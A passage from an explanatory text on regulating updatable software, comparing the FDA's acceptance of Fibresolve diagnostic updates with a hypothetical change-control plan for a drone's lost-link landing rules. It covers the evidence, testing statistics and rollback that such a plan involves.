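| Changes | Rules of the form "after four minutes, if the battery is below a threshold from 20 to 60 per cent, fly to a surveyed site" |
| Protocol | A program proves that the drone waits four minutes and can reach the site; engineers survey the site and simulate the flight; the maker installs the rule between flights |
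| Impact assessment | Battery gauge software raised to Level B; effects on air traffic and on other rules |
| If a rule fails | The maker records the failure and the drone keeps R1 |

The original R2 would fail, but the corrected one could pass. The maker could add a landing site that did not exist when the authority approved the plan, if the site passed the agreed survey. This is an advantage over approving a fixed list of rules. A rule that also depended on wind would need a new approval, because the plan does not mention wind.

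The drone also meets the condition in the medical device law because R1 is acceptable without any learned rule. A controller that must learn before it can keep a damaged aircraft flying would not meet it.

Imvaria had plenty of time to test version 2 because version 1 was still in use. A drone maker that installed rules between flights would also have plenty of time. Tests done in flight would have to finish within the four minutes before the drone's first permitted turn. A check like the 22-second one on the lost-link agent might fit, but nobody could survey a landing site in that time. A controller that changes its numbers 80 times a second leaves no time for a separate acceptance test after each change.

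Aircraft also need much stronger evidence where a failure could be catastrophic. The FDA considered Fibresolve slightly beneficial as an aid to diagnosis, even though it missed more than half of the patients with the disease in its main test set. If a new drone rule passed all of 300 randomly chosen simulations, its maker could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the rule fails less than about 1 per cent of the time. That is far too weak to show that the rule meets the one-in-a-billion target for catastrophic failures. An aviation plan would therefore have to rely on proofs or monitors for its main safety properties and use simulations as supporting evidence.

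The FDA accepted Fibresolve's many false positives partly because specialists discuss each case before they treat the patient. But nobody can review the drone's decision once the radio link has failed. Software that advises a pilot, such as the air-taxi copilot, is more like Fibresolve, if the pilot has time to question the advice.

A bad update is also easier to withdraw from Fibresolve than from the drone. The analysis runs in the cloud, so Imvaria could presumably restore version 1 for every hospital at once. Doctors can also look at the original scans again. The FDA asks makers whether they have criteria for going back to an earlier version, but does not require them. The drone's maker could restore R1 between flights just as easily, but doing so in flight could leave the drone without enough battery to reach base.
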